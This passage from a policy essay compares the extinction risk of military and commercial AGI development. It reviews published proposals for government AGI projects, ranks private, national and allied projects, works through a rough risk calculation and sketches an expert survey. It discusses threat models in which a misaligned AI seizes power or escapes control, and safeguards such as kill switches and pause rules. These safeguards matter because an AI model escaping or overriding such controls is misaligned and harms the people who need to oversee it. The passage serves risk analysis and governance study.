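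Writing by Chinese defence experts is more informative. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, found that many of the writers doubted whether AI was trustworthy enough for war. American officers have similar doubts, which suggests that concern about unreliable weapons is not limited to democracies. However, the articles are mostly about battlefield systems, and their writers do not set policy. Procurement records are closer to decisions, but the review of them that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite mainly shows an interest in detecting American ships and satellites.

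American claims about China cannot fill the gap. In the June memorandum, Trump accused unnamed competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but offered no evidence. He may be right, but the belief could do harm even if he is wrong, because a government that expects its rival's AI to be uncontrolled has another reason to rush its own.

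## Published comparisons and a worked estimate

Policy documents show how a defence ministry talks about control, but not whether its AGI would be safer than a company's. A few writers have compared state-run AGI projects with company-run ones, and they disagree about which is safer. None directly compares military with commercial development, so their conclusions need some adjusting to apply here.

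### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagines AI companies and cloud providers forming a joint venture with the government, on terms like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He doesn't expect outright nationalisation. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He calls the result "integrally a defense project", so it would count as military development.

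Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of theft is almost enough by itself to justify a government project. A private company probably can't stop Chinese intelligence from copying its model's weights, and once they are stolen, safety depends mostly on the thief's precautions. He also expects competing companies to race through the period when AI systems are rapidly improving AI, whereas a government that had merged them could use part of its lead to work on safety.

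He also wants a "sane chain of command". He thinks superintelligence would be a weapon, and he would rather have it under laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders than under a chief executive. This is a good argument about misuse, but it has less to do with misalignment, because a misaligned AI would not need an order to seize power, so a general would have nothing to refuse.

The chain of command would also have to make safety decisions. In Aschenbrenner's example, tests of a system's alignment give ambiguous results, and a three-month delay would make everyone more confident. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He doesn't say what the government should do. A company's leaders might never see those reports, which would leave them less informed but less frightened.

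Aschenbrenner is more confident that the project will happen than that it will go well. He describes his main claim as a prediction, not a recommendation, and is "not confident" that a government would handle the dangers competently, though he thinks start-ups would do worse. As of December 2026, the companies are still separate and the Pentagon is still publicly their customer, but his deadline has not passed.

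*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, laboratory executives and data centre builders, to examine how such a project could work or fail. It reports severe weaknesses in the security of frontier AI. This finding supports Aschenbrenner's worry about theft, but a government could also respond by protecting the companies where they are.

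### One Western project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note published by the research organisation Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson see no reason in principle why the government could not provide or require strong security at several companies. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but it would be a more tempting target and might provoke earlier and more serious attacks.

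Merging the Western projects would reduce racing between them but also remove some healthy competition. Rival companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Regulation might reduce the harmful racing while keeping these benefits.

A merger could widen or narrow the West's lead over China. Pooling the West's chips would speed up Western work, and a larger lead would leave more time to pause later. But bureaucracy might slow the project down, and China might merge its own projects in response. Hadshar and Davidson add that if the government set up the project to beat China, it might find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment. This is a strong objection to Aschenbrenner's plan because it applies even if the merger produces the lead he wants.

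Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project could raise or lower the risk of AI takeover, and their best guess is that it would not lower the risk much. They still think centralising is "probably net bad" because it could let a small group seize permanent power. This objection is serious, but it isn't about extinction. They call their conclusion very uncertain and say they have not modelled the trade-offs. They also put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10 percent. Someone with a much higher estimate might accept more concentrated power in exchange for even a small fall in takeover risk.

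### Ranking private, national and allied projects

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, ranks private projects, national projects and a US-led project with allies on seven properties:

| Property | First place | Second place | Last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
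| Safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Avoiding harmful races | Allied | Private | National |
| Keeping the peace | Allied | Private | National |
| Resistance to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

A "safe" project is one that deploys an advanced AI only after rigorous testing has shown it to be safe and aligned. Belfield suggests that companies may be less likely to meet this standard because investors and limited cash push them to release products quickly, and because others would suffer part of the harm from a disaster.

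A national project ranks last on avoiding harmful races, which Belfield notes can lead to shortcuts on safety. It isn't clear how much of this the safety ranking already includes. If it includes little, a national project could be less safe than a private one after all. With one point for first place, two for second and three for last, private and national projects score 16 each. These totals mean little, because somebody concerned only with extinction would ignore some rows, such as legitimacy, and weight others much more heavily.

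Belfield prefers a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Allies and companies would want evidence before committing money, which would make it harder for one leader to take a very risky decision alone. An adversary would also have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because the United States would struggle to get so many partners to agree secretly to such an attack. Belfield concedes that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns, and that the field has no consensus on which kind of project would be best.

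Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours a similar coalition over a purely American project, private companies or a project run by the United Nations. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, but leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. A later footnote gives the idea weaker support, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment. If they do, a commercial developer would have an advantage over a ministry, which might lack those incentives.

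The most pessimistic comparison, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates the risk of losing control "high" both for an American national project and for lightly regulated companies. It rates the risk of war high for the national project and medium for the companies, and the risk of misuse low for the national project and high for the companies. The scale has only three levels, so two projects could differ considerably in risk and both be rated high. People who expect disaster from any developer also have little room to rate one as worse.

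### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI. The report assumes that it has done so and proposes seven features to make the project safer:

1. Channels that carry warnings quickly to the project's leaders and protect staff who disagree with them.
2. Rules for pausing. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people.
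3. A civilian-led board of technical experts, with legal power to stop the project from training or using a model.
4. Auditors who look for weaknesses in the safety work, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe.
5. A division that tracks rivals' progress and plans for crises.
6. A project to develop ways of verifying international agreements on AI.
7. A plan for using AI to do research, with limits on how much authority it gets.

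Hastings-Woodhouse describes the list as informed by semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The report doesn't say how many experts took part or what they were asked, so readers can't tell how widely the experts supported each feature.

Some features would guard against mistakes governments have made before. The division that tracks rivals would be separate from the teams building AGI, because developers who want to go faster have a reason to exaggerate how close an enemy is. That might help prevent another false alarm like the missile gap. The board's power would come from an act of Congress, so the project's leaders could not rewrite its rules as easily as a company can rewrite its safety framework.

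A single project could also set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it, though a foreign rival still could. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the rules to delay AGI, because nobody can yet make a convincing case that a system much more capable than today's is safe. A government that feared an enemy would be tempted to drop the rules to avoid that delay.

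### State projects that are not military

These works differ in what they compare and in how military their state project would be:

| Work | Comparison | Is the state project military? |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | A government-led project with start-ups | Yes |
| Hadshar and Davidson | One Western project with several | Not necessarily, though close to the government |
| Belfield | Private, national and allied projects | Not necessarily, though the model is a fighter programme |
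| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | A US national project with lightly regulated companies | Usually, though softer versions might not be |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | None | Partly, with a civilian-led board |

A state can run a huge project without putting its armed forces in charge, as the United States did when NASA, a civilian agency, ran the Apollo programme. A civilian AGI project of the kind Chessen and Martell want would not need to train its system to defeat anyone, and it could publish more of its safety research. But Apollo was also a race against the Soviet Union, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes both it and the Manhattan Project as aimed largely at gaining or displaying dominance over other nations. Civilian control would therefore do more to avoid training the system against an enemy than to reduce the political rivalry surrounding the project.

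The arguments about theft and about merging competitors apply to any state project, civilian or military. These comparisons largely leave out training against an enemy, which is specific to military development. They also largely leave out the experience of controlling nuclear weapons, apart from Aschenbrenner's appeal to the chain of command. Someone who accepted Belfield's view that national projects are safer than private ones would still have to decide how much training against an enemy would reduce that advantage.

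### A worked estimate

A rough calculation can show how the separate arguments combine. The chance that a developer's AGI causes extinction is the product of three probabilities:

risk = P(the system is misaligned) × P(nobody stops it, if it is misaligned) × P(extinction, if nobody stops it)

The inputs below are illustrations, not measurements or forecasts:

| Case | Misaligned | Nobody stops it | Ends in extinction | Risk |
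|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0% |
| Military, if racing and secrecy dominate | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.6% |
| Military, if caution and security dominate | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1% |

In the middle row, military development adds 1.6 percentage points to the risk, because haste and training against an enemy make misalignment more likely and secrecy leaves fewer people able to notice it. In the bottom row, it lowers the risk by 0.9 percentage points, because the ministry tests its system for longer than a company would and guards it better.

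Whether the military project is more dangerous than the commercial one depends on the chance of misalignment. Lowering only that input in the middle row, from 0.15 to 0.07, reduces the risk to 1.7 percent, which is below the commercial figure. Lowering only the chance that nobody stops the system, from 0.6 to 0.4, reduces the risk to 2.4 percent, and the military project is still more dangerous. Starting from the bottom row, raising the chance of misalignment makes the military project more dangerous, but raising the chance that nobody stops the system does not.

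This result depends on the ranges chosen. The chance of misalignment roughly doubles between the two military cases, while the chance that nobody stops the system rises by only half. Somebody who thinks secrecy matters more could use a wider range for the second chance. If the chance of misalignment is 0.15, the military project becomes safer when the chance that nobody stops the system is below one third. If the chance of misalignment is 0.07, the military project becomes more dangerous when the chance that nobody stops the system is above 0.71.

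The last input, the probability that a system kills everyone once nobody can stop it, is the same in every row, so it doesn't affect which developer is safer. Using the same value may understate the risk from a military system, which could be more likely to kill everyone if it counts some deaths as a gain or already controls weapons. In the bottom row, the probability would have to rise from 0.4 to 0.71 to cancel the benefit of the ministry's caution.

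Someone unsure which military case is more realistic can give each a 50 percent chance, which produces an average risk of 2.4 percent, slightly higher than the commercial figure. Military and commercial development are equally risky when the racing case has about a 35 percent chance. With these inputs, a person could think the cautious case is more likely and still expect military development to be more dangerous on average, because the racing case raises the risk above the commercial figure by more than the cautious case lowers it.

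The commercial inputs are also open to dispute. They imply a 5 percent chance that a misaligned system exists and nobody stops it. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions, a probability at least ten times as high. The table's military adjustments don't simply carry over to figures that high, because they could push the result above 100 percent.

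### Wars over the project

The calculation leaves out people who die in a war over AGI rather than because of a misaligned system. A separate term can cover them:

added risk = P(the project provokes a major war) × P(the war causes an extinction-level outcome)

Only wars that a commercial project would not have provoked count here. Katzke and Futerman warn, for example, that a rival might pre-emptively strike data centres or chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited.

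If a military project adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a major war, and such a war has a 2 percent chance of an extinction-level outcome, the added risk is 0.1 percentage points. This raises the bottom row from 1.1 to 1.2 percent. To cancel the whole benefit of caution, the project would have to add 44 points to the chance of war, or about 9 points if a major war had a 10 percent chance of an extinction-level outcome. The 2 percent figure fits better with RAND's finding that even a full nuclear exchange would probably leave survivors, though they might not be able to rebuild.

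A war could also change the other inputs. An attack that destroyed the project would prevent its AGI from escaping, while one that only damaged the project might frighten the government into skipping tests. Most of the extinction risk from provoking an enemy could come from that kind of haste, and it should be counted only once, in the chance of misalignment.

### Asking experts to compare

None of these works includes a survey that asked experts for separate probabilities for the two kinds of developer. The survey of national security officials gave a single figure for losing control of AI, regardless of who built it.

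Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) comes closer to a comparative forecast, with estimates of AI takeover risk ranging from 7 percent in Plan A to 75 percent in Plan E. In Plan B, the US government helps secure extra time for safety work. In Plan D, a small team inside a company works on safety with limited computing power, and in Plan E hardly anyone makes a dedicated safety effort. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* (2025) uses the same plans. It describes C and D as the most likely, and as significantly more likely to end in doom than A and B.

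Plans with government involvement are on the safer side of this scale, but the plans differ in how much effort goes into safety rather than in who builds the AGI. A ministry that used its lead to prepare for war would not be following Plan B. If safety effort matters as much as Greenblatt thinks, the choice of developer matters largely because it affects that effort.

A survey could ask the comparative question like this:

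> Suppose that in 2028 the US president tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the Pentagon takes over the leading company's AGI project and runs it for military purposes. If it lands tails, the company keeps the project and sells the AGI it builds. Other companies continue as before, and AGI arrives in 2030 either way. In each case, what is the chance that AI, or a war over AI, kills all humans by 2080, or so many that recovery is unlikely?

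A government would be most likely to take over an AGI project when war already seemed close, so experts who were simply asked about worlds with military AGI might blame the ministry for dangers that existed before it stepped in. Deciding the takeover by coin toss avoids this problem because the two worlds are the same until the decision. They can still differ in anything the decision causes, such as a Chinese crash programme. Asking separately about misalignment, stopping the system, extinction and war would show where experts disagree.

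Each expert should probably answer for both developers. Suppose the true average difference is 1.6 percentage points, as in the racing case. If half the experts answered for each developer, and their answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the survey would need about 2,500 people in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. If everyone answered for both, and the differences between each person's two answers had a standard deviation of 5 points, about 80 people would be enough. However, people who see both versions may report a difference because they think one is expected.
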